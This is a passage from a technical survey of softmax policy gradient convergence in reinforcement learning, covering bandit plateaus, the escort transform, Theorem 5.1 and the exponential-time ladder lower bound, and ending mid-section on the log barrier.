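A learner that can start only at s₀ has to create its own coverage. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) does this by keeping every policy learned so far. It repeatedly picks one at random, runs it from s₀ and stops at a random time, which gives a varied set of starting states for the next round of training. The algorithm adds a reward bonus for state-action pairs that these policies rarely visit, then learns a new policy with the natural policy gradient and adds it to the collection. In the corridor, the bonus would reward each new policy for going beyond the states the earlier ones had reached. For tabular problems, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε.

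They tested the algorithm on a harder version of the corridor. The agent's first action takes it into one of two chains of length H, one ending in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. At each step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. Each correct action gives a reward of −1/H, so the immediate rewards favour the actions that lead to a dead end. The table shows the share of 20 runs that succeeded. PPO is a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and RND is a standard bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

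| Algorithm | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the RND bonus, PPO usually reached the end of one chain, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and stopped exploring the other. PC-PG kept its earlier policies, so it continued to cover both.

Other algorithms explore by adding a bonus to each value estimate, with larger bonuses where data are scarce. *Nearly Optimal Policy Optimization with Stable at Any Time Guarantee* (2021) takes this approach, and its guarantee does not depend on D.

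Later papers extended the idea to linear MDPs, where transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of d known features, so the number of states can be infinite. The algorithm in *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient* (Liu, 2023) needs on the order of d²/ε³ samples. *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds a short warm-up phase that explores without using rewards. The resulting algorithm's total shortfall over K episodes grows as √K, up to logarithmic factors, so reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε² episodes.

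These linear-MDP algorithms define the policy implicitly, through a formula involving past value estimates, so choosing an action can take a lot of computation. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Asad and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an explicit softmax policy built on features. Without assumptions about coverage, its algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes if each update uses fresh data, and 1/ε² if it reuses old data. The policy's features must be expressive enough to approximate the estimated action values.

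All these methods can return to the start. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) studies a learner that has only one uninterrupted run. Its method also uses on the order of 1/ε² samples, but the result assumes that some optimal policy explores the states sufficiently by itself. This assumption is demanding in a corridor, where the optimal policy passes through each state once and then stays at the far end.

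## Three slot machines: how softmax ascent is drawn towards the second-best choice

In the corridor, the gradient was almost zero because the start distribution did not cover the distant states. Softmax ascent can also stall in a problem with a single state, where there are no other states to cover. The usual example is a row of slot machines, called a bandit problem. The agent picks one machine, or arm, per episode, and each arm has a different average reward. Suppose three arms have averages of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Computing exact gradients requires these averages, which are enough to pick the first arm directly, so any delay comes from gradient ascent on the logits.

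### A step that makes the best arm less likely

An episode lasts one period, so the value of a policy is its mean reward, V = Σₐ π(a)r(a), and the advantage of an arm is r(a) − V. The visitation and discount factors drop out of the softmax gradient, and a step of size η changes each logit by

η π(a)(r(a) − V)

Suppose the policy chooses the second arm 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.893.

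| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.107 | +0.0011η |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.98 | +0.007 | +0.0069η |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.793 | −0.0079η |

The best arm's advantage is 15 times the second arm's, but its probability is 98 times smaller. The second arm's logit therefore rises more than six times as fast, and the best arm's probability falls by about 0.00006η. The mean reward still goes up, because the policy chooses the worst arm less often.

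The worst arm causes this by keeping the mean reward below 0.9, which gives the second arm a positive advantage. With only the first two arms, the mean reward would always lie between 0.9 and 1.0, so the second arm's advantage would be negative and every step would make the best arm more likely.

We can work out when the best arm's logit rises at least as fast as the second arm's. The advantages average to zero under the policy, so the condition is

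2 π(best)(r(best) − V) ≥ π(worst)(V − r(worst))

Near the policy that always chooses the second arm, V is about 0.9, and the best arm has to be at least four times as likely as the worst. If the second arm paid 0.99 instead of 0.9, the best arm would have to be about 45 times as likely.

Ascent eventually meets this condition because it makes the worst arm rare. An approximation for small steps gives the time this takes when starting from the policy in the table. The best arm's probability first falls from 1% to about 0.6%. With a step size of 0.4, this decline lasts about 1,000 steps, and the best arm overtakes the second-best after 4,000 to 5,000 steps.

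### Stationary points at infinity

As in the machine problem, the gradient is never zero at finite logits, because that would require r(a) = V for every arm, which is impossible when the arms pay different amounts. The gradient vanishes only in the limit, as the policy approaches one that always chooses the same arm, whether good or bad. The suboptimal "stationary points" of softmax therefore lie at infinity, and the near-deterministic policies close to them still have a small, nonzero gradient.

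Ascent cannot end at one of the bad points if the steps are small enough that the mean reward never falls. It cannot approach the worst arm, because the mean reward starts above 0.1. Suppose it approached the second arm. The mean reward would then rise towards 0.9 without ever exceeding it. The best arm always has a positive advantage, so its logit only rises, and the second arm's logit would have to grow without bound for the best arm's probability to vanish. The changes in the three logits sum to zero at every step, so the worst arm's logit would fall without bound. The worst arm would then become far rarer than the best one. But the mean reward equals

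0.9 + 0.1 π(best) − 0.8 π(worst)

which would then exceed 0.9, a contradiction.

### A gradient inequality that depends on the policy

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* uses the same three rewards to show that the mean reward is not concave in the logits. Equal logits give a mean reward of 0.6667, and logits of log 9, log 16 and log 25 give 0.5180. The average of these two is 0.5923, but the mean reward at the midpoint of the logits is lower, at 0.5917. So proving a convergence rate again requires some form of gradient domination.

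The paper proves that when the best arm is unique

‖∇V‖ ≥ π(best) · (r(best) − V)

The paper calls this a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality. In the 1960s, Łojasiewicz studied inequalities relating a function's gradient to its distance from the optimum. "Non-uniform" means that the factor multiplying the distance varies with the policy. The one-line proof is that the gradient is at least as long as any of its components, and the best arm's component equals the right-hand side.

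The factor π(best) makes the inequality weak where a guarantee would be most useful, but no positive constant can replace it. The paper shows this with rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½. The policy falls short of the optimum by 1 − 2ε, but its gradient has length at most 3ε. At ε = 0.005, the shortfall is 0.99 and the gradient's length is 0.012, slightly above the 0.0099 that the inequality guarantees. Dividing ε by a thousand divides the gradient's length by about a thousand and hardly changes the shortfall.

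This policy splits its choices almost evenly between two arms, so it is not near-deterministic. Those two arms pay the same, so moving probability between them doesn't change the expected reward, and the policy rarely chooses the only arm that pays more. A plateau under softmax therefore requires only that the policy rarely chooses the best arm.

### How fast the gap closes

For rewards between 0 and 1, the mean reward is 5/2-smooth in the logits, so a step of size 2/5 raises it by at least a fifth of the squared gradient length. Let δ be the distance to the optimal value, and let c be the lowest probability that the best arm has at any point in the run. Inserting the inequality gives

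δ_new ≤ δ − c²δ²/5

Projected gradient ascent satisfies a similar recursion, and the result is again a 1/t rate:

δ after t steps ≤ 5/(c²t)

The paper's theorem prints the bound as 1/(c²t), but the lemma on which it rests includes the 5.

The constant c is positive because the best arm's probability is positive at every step and tends to 1. It is hard to know in advance because it depends on the whole path, not only the start. The paper shows that, with three arms, the best arm's probability never falls again once its ratio to the worst arm's probability reaches the threshold, which is 4 for these rewards. In the example above, c is about 0.006 and the bound is about 139,000/t. The bound guarantees a gap of 0.05 only after 2.8 million steps, although ascent reaches that gap in fewer than 5,000.

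Starting from the uniform policy removes the bound's dependence on the path. If the best arm is at least as likely as every other arm, its larger advantage makes its logit rise fastest, so it stays the most likely arm and its probability never falls. With K arms, that probability starts at 1/K, so c = 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t, or 45/t for three arms.

No choice of step sizes up to 1 can improve on the 1/t rate. Let Δ be the difference between the best reward and the second best. The paper proves that for large enough t

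δ after t steps ≥ Δ²/(6t)

The reason is that the gradient's norm is at most √2 δ/Δ, so the steps shrink as the policy approaches the optimum. For the three arms, the lower bound is about 0.0017/t, about 27,000 times smaller than the upper bound from a uniform start, and the paper leaves closing this difference as an open problem. Once the best arm has almost all the probability, a direct approximation gives a gap of about 1.7/t for three arms and a step size of 0.4, whatever the rewards are.

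Projected gradient ascent, by contrast, reaches an exactly optimal policy in finitely many steps. But softmax ascent loses little reward during its slow final approach, because the policy is already good by then. A small c is more serious, because it can keep the policy bad for most of the run.

### A good start and a bad start

The paper demonstrates this with two starting policies that both put 94% of the probability on the worst arm and differ only in how they divide the remaining 6% between the other two arms.

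| Start | Best | Second | Worst | Result with step size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | Close to optimal after 100 steps |
| Bad | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | More than 7,000 steps to leave the second arm |

Both runs soon move away from the worst arm because the other two have large advantages, but they differ in which arm replaces it. From the good start, the best arm is more likely than the second-best and has the larger advantage, so its logit always rises faster. From the bad start, the best arm's advantage is 0.851 and the second-best arm's is 0.751, but the second-best arm is five times as likely, so its logit initially rises 4.4 times as fast. By the time the worst arm has become rare, the policy almost always chooses the second-best arm.

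The delay can be much longer with more arms. In one run with five arms, ascent spent about 8 million steps near a suboptimal arm. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, made convergence much faster from the same start.

### The softmax gravity well

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), a second paper from the same group, calls this behaviour the "softmax gravity well". Suboptimal deterministic policies attract the path of gradient ascent and then slow it down. Mei, Xiao and colleagues ran ascent 20 times on six-armed problems with random rewards and starts, and called a start good if the best arm's probability had reached 99% after 30,000 steps. From the other starts, the policy stayed close to a suboptimal arm and eventually converged, but took many orders of magnitude longer.

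They also prove a lower bound on the escape time. Suppose the best arm pays Δ more than all the others, which pay the same. Then 1/π(best) falls by at most 4.5Δ per step for any step sizes up to 1. With Δ = 0.1 and an initial probability of one in a million, the best arm needs at least 2.2 million steps to reach a probability of 10%. In simulations, the escape time also grew in proportion to the initial 1/π(best).

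This bound measures only the slow climb, because nothing in the example draws the ascent towards a bad arm. When all the other arms give the same reward, the mean reward can rise only if the best arm becomes more likely, so its probability never falls. Adding an even worse third arm draws the ascent towards the second-best arm at first, which makes the best arm less likely and lengthens the climb.

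The two effects compound when the best two arms are close in value. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) simulates arms that pay 1, 1 − Δ and 0, starting with 94% of the probability on the second arm. As Δ fell from 0.5 to 0.01, the escape time grew faster than 1/Δ. The small-step approximation used earlier gives growth of order 1/Δ². One factor of 1/Δ comes from the slower climb and the other from the attraction, which lasts until the best arm's probability has fallen to a level proportional to Δ.

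With a uniform start, softmax ascent is not drawn towards the second-best arm, but it is still slow, because the best of K arms starts with a probability of only 1/K. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025), which concerns learning from logged decisions, constructs a problem in which the number of steps softmax ascent needs to leave a suboptimal region from a uniform start grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

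Mei and colleagues tried two simple remedies on a problem with 50 arms, and both failed. The first was to divide the step size by the best arm's probability, which requires knowing which arm is best. After about a million steps, the policy was still on a plateau. The second was to divide the gradient by its length, so that steps stay large where the gradient is small. They have no rigorous explanation for why this one failed. Both remedies may have failed partly because they lengthen the step without changing its direction. In the first table, the second arm's logit would still rise six times as fast as the best arm's.

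### The escort transform

Mei and colleagues propose replacing the exponential in softmax with a power. The escort transform sets

π(a) = |θ(a)|ᵖ / Σ_b |θ(b)|ᵖ

for some p ≥ 1, and the derivative of the mean reward becomes

∂V/∂θ(a) = (p/‖θ‖ₚ) · sgn θ(a) · π(a)^(1−1/p) · (r(a) − V)

where sgn is the sign and ‖θ‖ₚ is the p-th root of Σ_b |θ(b)|ᵖ. Softmax multiplies each advantage by π(a), whereas the escort transform multiplies it by a smaller power of π(a). A probability of 0.01 becomes a factor of 0.1 with p = 2 and a factor of 1 with p = 1. As p grows, the behaviour approaches that of softmax.

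With p = 2, each parameter is proportional to the square root of its arm's probability, up to sign. A small step then changes every arm's probability by a percentage proportional to its advantage. The best arm has the largest advantage, so its probability always grows relative to the second-best arm's, however small it is. The natural policy gradient follows the same path in the limit of small steps. Consistent with this, Mei and colleagues observed that mirror descent, a closely related method, performed much like the escort transform with p = 2.

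In the three-arm example, with the step size of 0.2‖θ‖² used in the paper's bandit experiments, each update multiplies the ratio of the best arm's probability to the second arm's by about 1.08. The best arm therefore overtakes the second after about 60 steps, compared with more than 4,000 under softmax.

The convergence bound improves accordingly. For p = 1 or p ≥ 2, and with suitable step sizes, the gap after t steps is at most

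9K^(1/p) / (c^(2−2/p) t)

This table compares the bounds for three arms when the best arm's probability never falls below 1%.

| Transform | General bound | Three arms, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5/(c²t) | 50,000/t |
| Escort, p = 4 | 9K^(1/4)/(c^(3/2)t) | about 11,800/t |
| Escort, p = 2 | 9K^(1/2)/(ct) | about 1,560/t |
| Escort, p = 1 | 9K/t | 27/t |

A smaller p makes the bound depend more strongly on the number of arms, so it is not always better. Comparing the two factors shows that p = 1 gives the lowest bound only if c is below 1/√K. With p = 1, the objective also has kinks where a parameter is zero, and the learning curves in the three-arm experiment were less regular than with p ≥ 2.

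Mei and colleagues tested the transform on problems with 10, 50 and 100 arms, with 20 random rewards and starts for each size. With p = 2 it converged quickly at every size and clearly outperformed softmax. They also tested it on a grid of four rooms, which goes beyond the single state that the bound covers. The grid had one goal worth 1.0 and four worth 0.7. A small neural network with a softmax output often got stuck on the lesser goals, while the same network with an escort output and p = 2 quickly found the best one. They searched the same range of learning rates for both methods and used exact gradients, so the comparison isolates the effect of the transform fairly well.

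They also trained a network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST by maximising the probability it gives to the correct label. Training with softmax went through plateaus even when the initial predictions were nearly uniform, but training with an escort output with p = 4 did not. The theory assumes exact gradients, while these were estimated from small batches of images, so escort's advantage can persist under some noise.

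The transform has practical drawbacks. Multiplying every parameter by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the parameter vector, and every step makes that vector longer. The gradient shrinks as the vector gets longer, so the step size has to grow during training. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, describe this as a limitation and note that the guarantees do not extend to estimated gradients. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) adds that the parameters cannot all be zero, a value at which softmax gives the uniform policy.

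Labbi and colleagues study another family of replacements for softmax. In one of them, as an arm's parameter drops below the others, its probability falls as a power of the gap rather than exponentially. With this replacement and a matching penalty on the objective, they prove a convergence rate that is polynomial in all the problem's parameters, even when the gradients are estimates.

### Keeping softmax and changing the update

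Reweighting the gradient can also remove the attraction without giving up softmax. Mei and Osband analyse an update that multiplies each arm's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the arm's advantage multiplied by −log π(a), which is large for rare arms. Rare arms with a negative advantage therefore receive a weight close to zero. In the limiting version, every arm with a negative advantage drops out of the gradient.

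In the first table, this removes the contribution of the worst arm, which had been drawing the step towards the second arm. The best arm's logit then rises by about 0.0010η, and the second arm's falls by about 0.0009η instead of rising by 0.0069η.

The slow climb remains. For the limiting version, Mei and Osband prove that a policy near suboptimal arm j needs at most

4K / (Δ(1 − π(j))) · log(π(j)/π(best))

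units of time either to make the best arm as likely as arm j or to move out of the region near arm j. Here π is the initial policy and Δ is the difference between the rewards of the best arm and arm j. The result applies if the best arm has at least a 1/K share of the probability that is not on arm j. They describe the bound as logarithmic in the initial ratio of probabilities, but it also contains the factor 1/(1 − π(j)), which grows much faster than the logarithm as the start moves closer to arm j. In their simulations with arms that pay 1, 1 − Δ and 0, the escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ, a clear improvement on softmax ascent.

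They also trained a neural network to predict the same wrong digit for every MNIST image, for up to 10,000 steps, before rewarding it for correct answers. After another 10,000 steps, ordinary policy gradient had a higher error the longer this initial training had lasted, while the weighted method had about the same error in every case.

The new update does not follow the gradient of the mean reward, however, and it can itself get stuck at a bad policy when states share a parameter. In an example by Mei and Osband, an episode begins in one of two equally likely states, and the policy takes one action with the same probability p in both. That action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, while the alternative earns nothing. The mean reward is −45p, so ordinary gradient ascent correctly drives p towards zero. The limiting version of the weighted method ignores the −100 because the action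 has a negative advantage in that state. It settles at p = 1/11, where the mean reward is about −4.1.

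## Softmax ascent on any finite problem: convergence is certain but can take longer than exponential time

In the three-armed example, the rewards are fixed, so the same arm is best throughout training. With many states, the value of an action also depends on what the policy does afterwards. An optimal action can therefore be the worst one available while the policy still chooses poorly in later states, and softmax ascent then makes that action less likely.

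Agarwal and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that, under softmax gradient ascent, the value of every state converges to its optimal value from any initial logits. They assume a finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients, a start distribution μ that gives every state positive probability, and a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8. The theorem gives no bound on the number of steps, which can be enormous.

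### Why a vanishing gradient is not enough

The gradient domination lemma bounds the distance to the optimum by the first-order gain from changing the action probabilities. That gain can stay large while the softmax gradient vanishes, because each softmax derivative contains the extra factor π(a|s). An action with an advantage of 1 and a probability of one in a million adds as little to the gradient as an action with an advantage of 0.000002 and a probability of one half.

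The usual smoothness argument shows that the softmax gradient tends to zero. To conclude that the policy becomes optimal, Agarwal and colleagues also have to rule out a run in which the probability of a better action vanishes, which they do by tracking the logits.

### The proof by contradiction

For step sizes up to (1 − γ)²/5, no step lowers the value of any state. With the current advantages held fixed, the policy's average advantage in a state is a function of that state's logits, with derivatives π(a|s)A(s,a). Ascent therefore moves the logits in the direction that raises this average, and steps of this size are too short to overshoot. The average starts at zero, so the new policy's average is at least zero in every state. By the performance difference lemma, the value of each state does not fall.

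Since no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), V(s) and Q(s,a) converge to limits. These limits divide the actions in each state into three sets:

- **better** actions, whose limiting Q is above the limiting V;
- **level** actions, whose limiting Q equals it;
- **worse** actions, whose limiting Q is below it.

If no state has a better action, the limit is optimal by the performance difference lemma. In the slot machine example, if a run converged to the second arm, the best arm would be a better action, the second arm a level action and the worst arm a worse action. The earlier argument that this cannot happen is a special case of this proof.

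Suppose some state s has a better action b. Because μ covers s, d(s) is always at least (1 − γ)μ(s), which is positive. The gradient tends to zero but b's advantage does not, so b's probability tends to zero. The same reasoning applies to the worse actions, so in the limit all the probability is on the level actions.

From some step on, however, b's advantage is positive and its logit only rises. Its probability can then vanish only if the logit of some level action grows without bound. The changes in a state's logits sum to zero at every step, so some other action's logit must become arbitrarily low. Every worse action's logit also falls without bound. If one stayed above some bound, that action would become far more likely than the action whose logit becomes arbitrarily low. Its logit would then fall at least a fixed fraction as fast as the other's, and so without bound, which is a contradiction.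 The worse actions therefore become negligible even compared with b.

The level actions that always stay more likely than b have logits above b's. Since b's logit is bounded below and at least one of theirs grows without bound, the sum of their logits must also grow without bound. But the products π(a|s)A(s,a) sum to zero over the actions in a state, and b's product is positive, so the other actions' products must cancel it. The worse actions and the remaining level actions together cancel at most half of it, because the worse actions are too rare and the remaining level actions are less likely than b and have advantages close to zero. The products of the level actions that stay more likely than b must therefore have a negative sum. Each logit changes in proportion to its action's product, so the sum of these actions' logits falls at every step instead of growing. This contradiction shows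 that no better action exists.

The argument repeatedly relies on properties that hold from some step on, without bounding that step. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence time grows exponentially with some of the problem's quantities, such as the number of states.

### Start distributions that miss states

The proof uses the coverage assumption to infer that b's probability vanishes. Without that assumption, the gradient could also vanish because the policy stops visiting the state. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023), which studies softmax ascent with a finite horizon, describes the same obstacle. If episodes can begin only in some states, the chance of visiting a later state depends on the current policy and has no fixed lower bound.

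The counterexample in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, mentioned with the corridor, consists of separate slot-machine problems in which every action returns the agent to the same state. If μ omits a state, the derivatives for its logits are zero and ascent never changes the policy there, so that state's value may not converge to its optimum. This failure is mild, because no episode that starts from μ reaches the omitted state, and V(μ) still converges to its optimum.

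The paper leaves open whether ascent requires full coverage in unichain MDPs, where each policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. No proof or counterexample for this case seems to have appeared since.

A small example shows why the question is difficult when the policy can reach the omitted state. At the first decision, the agent either stops and collects ½ or goes on. At the second decision, the right action pays 1 and the wrong one pays nothing. Every episode begins at the first decision, the agent goes on with probability p, and it then chooses rightly with probability q. Without discounting, the value is

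V = ½(1 − p) + pq

If q is below ½, going on is worse than stopping, so ascent lowers p. A lower p means fewer visits to the second decision, so q rises more slowly. But p cannot reach zero before q reaches ½. The softmax derivative is p(1 − p)(q − ½) for going on and pq(1 − q) for the right action. Both contain the factor p, so rare visits slow both updates equally. For p to vanish, its logit would have to fall without bound, and the logit of the right action would meanwhile rise without bound. So q passes ½ first, and p then recovers.

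The recovery can take extremely long. The following values come from solving the equations for small steps, starting from p = ½.

| Initial q | Lowest value of p |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

The time to leave a plateau is proportional to 1/p, so when q starts at 0.01, ascent needs more than 10²⁰ steps. If half the episodes begin at the second decision, p falls only to about 2.5%. Good coverage therefore greatly shortens the plateau here, but it is not enough when the series of decisions is longer.

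### A 1/t rate with a hidden constant

*On the Global Convergence Rates* also supplies the rate that Theorem 5.1 lacks, by extending its inequality for slot machines to many states. If μ covers every state and the step size is (1 − γ)³/8, the distance to the optimal value after t steps is at most

16 |S| D² / (c² (1 − γ)⁶ μ_min t)

Here D is the distribution mismatch coefficient for an optimal policy started from μ, and μ_min is the smallest start probability. As with the slot machines, c is the lowest probability of the optimal action during the run, but here the minimum is also over all states. c is positive by Theorem 5.1, so the proof of the rate depends on the proof of convergence.

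On an easy problem, c can be well above zero. For the machine that wears out, running it when fresh and servicing it when worn have positive advantages under every policy with finite logits. If ascent starts from the coin-tosser, the probabilities of these actions only rise from 1/2, so c = 1/2. If half the starts are fresh and half are worn, and γ = 1/2, the bound is about 16,400/t. A direct approximation near the optimum gives a distance of about 64/t.

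In the slot-machine problem, starting from a uniform policy guaranteed that the best arm's probability never fell below 1/K. A general MDP has no such guarantee, because the optimal action may not have the highest value under the initial policy. *Structure Matters* (2024) restores the guarantee with a different algorithm, dynamic policy gradient, which trains the decision for one period while the policy for later periods stays fixed. The action values then don't change during training, so from a uniform start the best action's probability never falls below 1/|A|.

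*On the Global Convergence Rates* also proves that for large enough t, and for step sizes up to 1, the distance in any MDP is at least

(1 − γ)⁵ Δ² / (12t)

where Δ is the smallest loss from a single non-optimal action, as for projected ascent. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, this is about 10⁻¹³/t. It confirms that the rate cannot be faster than 1/t but gives no useful information about how long a moderately good policy takes to find.

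### A ladder of decisions

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, answered that question with a pessimistic lower bound. Their conditions are favourable to the method. The gradients are exact, episodes begin in every state equally often, the first policy chooses every available action with equal probability, and no state has more than three actions. For any γ above 0.96, any step size η below (1 − γ)²/5 and any sufficiently large number of states, of order at least (1 − γ)⁻⁶, they construct an MDP in which ascent needs at least

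(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps before the average of V*(s) − V(s) over all states falls to 0.07. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and do not depend on the problem.

The central part of the MDP is a ladder with H levels, where H is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Each level from the third up has a key state with three actions, which we call stop, continue and gamble. The table gives their approximate values without discounting, where p is a small probability.

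| Action | What happens | Value while lower levels are bad | Value once lower levels are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pays ½ + p/2 and ends the episode | ½ + p/2 | ½ + p/2 |
| Continue | Pays nothing and leads to the level below | Below ½ | 1 |
| Gamble | Pays ½ and ends the episode, except that with probability p it leads two levels down | Below ½ + p/2 | ½ + p |

The exact rewards contain powers of γ that make the "continue" action slightly worse than the other two until the level below has improved. On the way down to each key state, the agent passes through an intermediate state where it can also stop for a reward of about ½. At the two lowest levels, the right action gives a reward of about 1 and the wrong one about −1, and the episode then ends. The optimal policy continues at every level until it can collect the reward near the bottom.

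Li and colleagues add states to control how quickly ascent changes each part of the policy. The two lowest levels consist of many identical copies, each with its own logits. Few episodes visit any given copy, so its logits change by only about η/|S| per step, and ascent needs on the order of |S|/η steps to learn the right action there. A large group of "booster" states leads directly to the key and intermediate states, so episodes visit those much more often. Ascent therefore adapts the policy in the key states to the bad policy at the lower levels long before the lower levels improve.

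### The 1.5th power

For level s, let T be η times the number of steps ascent needs to make level s − 2 good. We leave out constants and powers of 1 − γ.

While level s − 2 is bad, continue is the worst action at level s. Its logit falls more and more slowly as the policy chooses it less often, and its probability is about 1/T by the end of this period. Once level s − 2 is good, gamble becomes slightly better than stop, but continue is still the worst action because it leads to level s − 1, which takes longer to improve.

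When level s − 1 also becomes good, continue is by far the best action, with a value of about 1 against about ½ for the others. But it is now so rare that its logit barely rises. Meanwhile, ascent moves probability from stop to gamble. Stop is more likely than continue, so its logit changes faster, and it falls until stop is almost as rare as continue. By then both logits are no higher than about −½ log T. The three logits sum to zero, so gamble's logit is at least about log T, and the probability of continuing is at most about

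exp(−½ log T) / exp(log T) = T^(−3/2)

For example, if T is a million, the exponentials of the three logits are about 0.001, 0.001 and 1,000,000, so the policy continues about once in a billion decisions. The escape time is proportional to the inverse of this probability, so level s needs at least about T^(3/2).

With the factors restored, the result for the number of steps tₛ at level s is

tₛ ≥ C √η (1 − γ)² (tₛ₋₂)^1.5

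where C is a constant. The following numbers only illustrate the growth. They assume γ = 0.99 and 10¹² states, and set every constant to 1.

| Level | Steps multiplied by η |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹² |
| 3 | 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 10¹⁷ |
| 7 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 9 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 11 | 2 × 10³⁸ |

The key states are a tiny fraction of all states, so bad decisions there would hardly affect the average value. Li and colleagues therefore give the booster states a second action, which gives a reward of about 0.45 and ends the episode nine times out of ten. As long as the state a booster leads to is bad, the booster's value is more than 0.22 below its optimum. Boosters make up more than 36% of all states, and over 90% of them lead to slow parts of the ladder. This makes the average shortfall at least about 0.22 · 0.36 · 0.9 ≈ 0.07, the threshold in the theorem.

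### How far this confirms the conjecture

The number of levels in the ladder, H, determines how many times the 1.5th power applies. In the proof, H is less than 0.19/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 there are at most 18 levels, so the power applies eight times and the number of steps grows roughly as |S|²⁶. With γ = 0.995 there are at most 37 levels, and the exponent is almost 1,500.

For a fixed γ, the bound is therefore polynomial in the number of states, although the degree can be huge. It grows faster than exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead rewards matter. The theorem also holds when 1/(1 − γ) grows with the number of states, up to the order of |S|^(1/6), and the bound then grows faster than exponentially in |S| too. In this sense Li and colleagues confirm the conjecture of Agarwal and colleagues, but a large number of states alone doesn't produce exponential time in their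 construction.

Their theorem is also more useful for understanding how convergence time grows than for judging problems of realistic size. Li and colleagues leave the constants c₁ and c₂ unspecified because their values would not be informative. With the constants used in the proof, the argument only works for more than 10⁴⁶ states. Smaller ladders may also be slow, but the theorem doesn't show it.

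Theorem 5.1 and the 1/t bound both hold on the ladder, where c is extremely small. We can estimate how small by inserting a uniform μ into the bound. If ascent needs N steps to bring the average distance down to 0.07, then c is at most of order

|S|² / ((1 − γ)³ √N)

The ladder has good coverage, unlike the long corridor, because episodes can begin in any state and D is at most |S|. Projected gradient ascent on the direct parameterisation would therefore come within ε of the optimum on the same ladder in a number of steps of order |S|³/((1 − γ)⁶ε²). Softmax ascent is slower because its gradient has an extra factor of π(a|s).

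Researchers already had a much better upper bound for the natural policy gradient than for softmax ascent, but as Li and colleagues point out, a better upper bound may only reflect a better proof. The lower bound shows that the natural policy gradient is faster on the ladder, because softmax ascent provably takes longer there than the natural policy gradient's upper bound.

### Larger and adaptive steps

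The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, which proved geometric convergence for projected ascent, also removes the limit on the step size for softmax ascent. A softmax step multiplies each probability in a state by exp(ηₛxₐ), where xₐ = π(a|s)A(s,a) and ηₛ is the effective step size in that state, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The new policy's average advantage over the old one is therefore proportional to

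Σₐ xₐ exp(ηₛxₐ)

The numbers xₐ sum to zero, and the exponential gives the larger ones more weight, so their weighted sum is never negative. Therefore no step, however large, lowers the value of any state, and convergence to the optimum follows for any constant step size.

Liu and colleagues also prove a 1/t rate for every constant step size. If the optimal policy is unique, the distance after t steps is at most

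|A| D_ρ / (c² (1 − γ)³ t) · (1 + (1 − γ)/(η μ_min))

where D_ρ is the largest ratio, over states, of the optimal policy's visitation to the start distribution ρ on which we judge the policy. For the machine with uniform starts, this is 4,160/t at a step size of 1/64, about a quarter of the earlier bound, and 128/t at a step size of 1.

The bound still contains the constant c, and Liu and colleagues cite the ladder as evidence that c can be very small. Larger steps may reduce c, because the change in a logit is proportional to η and a probability falls exponentially as its logit decreases. A single large step can therefore almost eliminate an action that looks bad only at first. The lower bound of Li and colleagues does not cover step sizes above (1 − γ)²/5, so it remains unclear whether a larger constant step size would solve the ladder quickly.

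Liu and colleagues show with a matching lower bound that no constant step size gives a rate faster than 1/t. Step sizes that adapt to the current policy can achieve geometric convergence. Li and colleagues had suggested adaptive step sizes as a possible remedy, but they analyzed only constant ones.

The 2025 survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* still presents the convergence theorem and the lower bound of Li and colleagues together as the main results on plain softmax ascent. Other work changes the objective. For example, *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves geometric convergence when the objective includes an entropy bonus.

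## Three changes that keep softmax policies off the plateau: log barrier, entropy bonus and natural gradient

Softmax ascent crosses plateaus slowly because its gradient contains the factor π(a|s). One remedy is to change the objective by penalizing small probabilities (a log barrier) or rewarding random choices (an entropy bonus). Another is to keep the objective and rescale the gradient, as the natural policy gradient does. The results below all assume a tabular policy and exact gradients, but the methods' guarantees differ greatly.

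### The log barrier

Agarwal and colleagues replace the value V(μ) with

L(θ) = V(μ) + λ/(|S||A|) · Σ log π(a|s)

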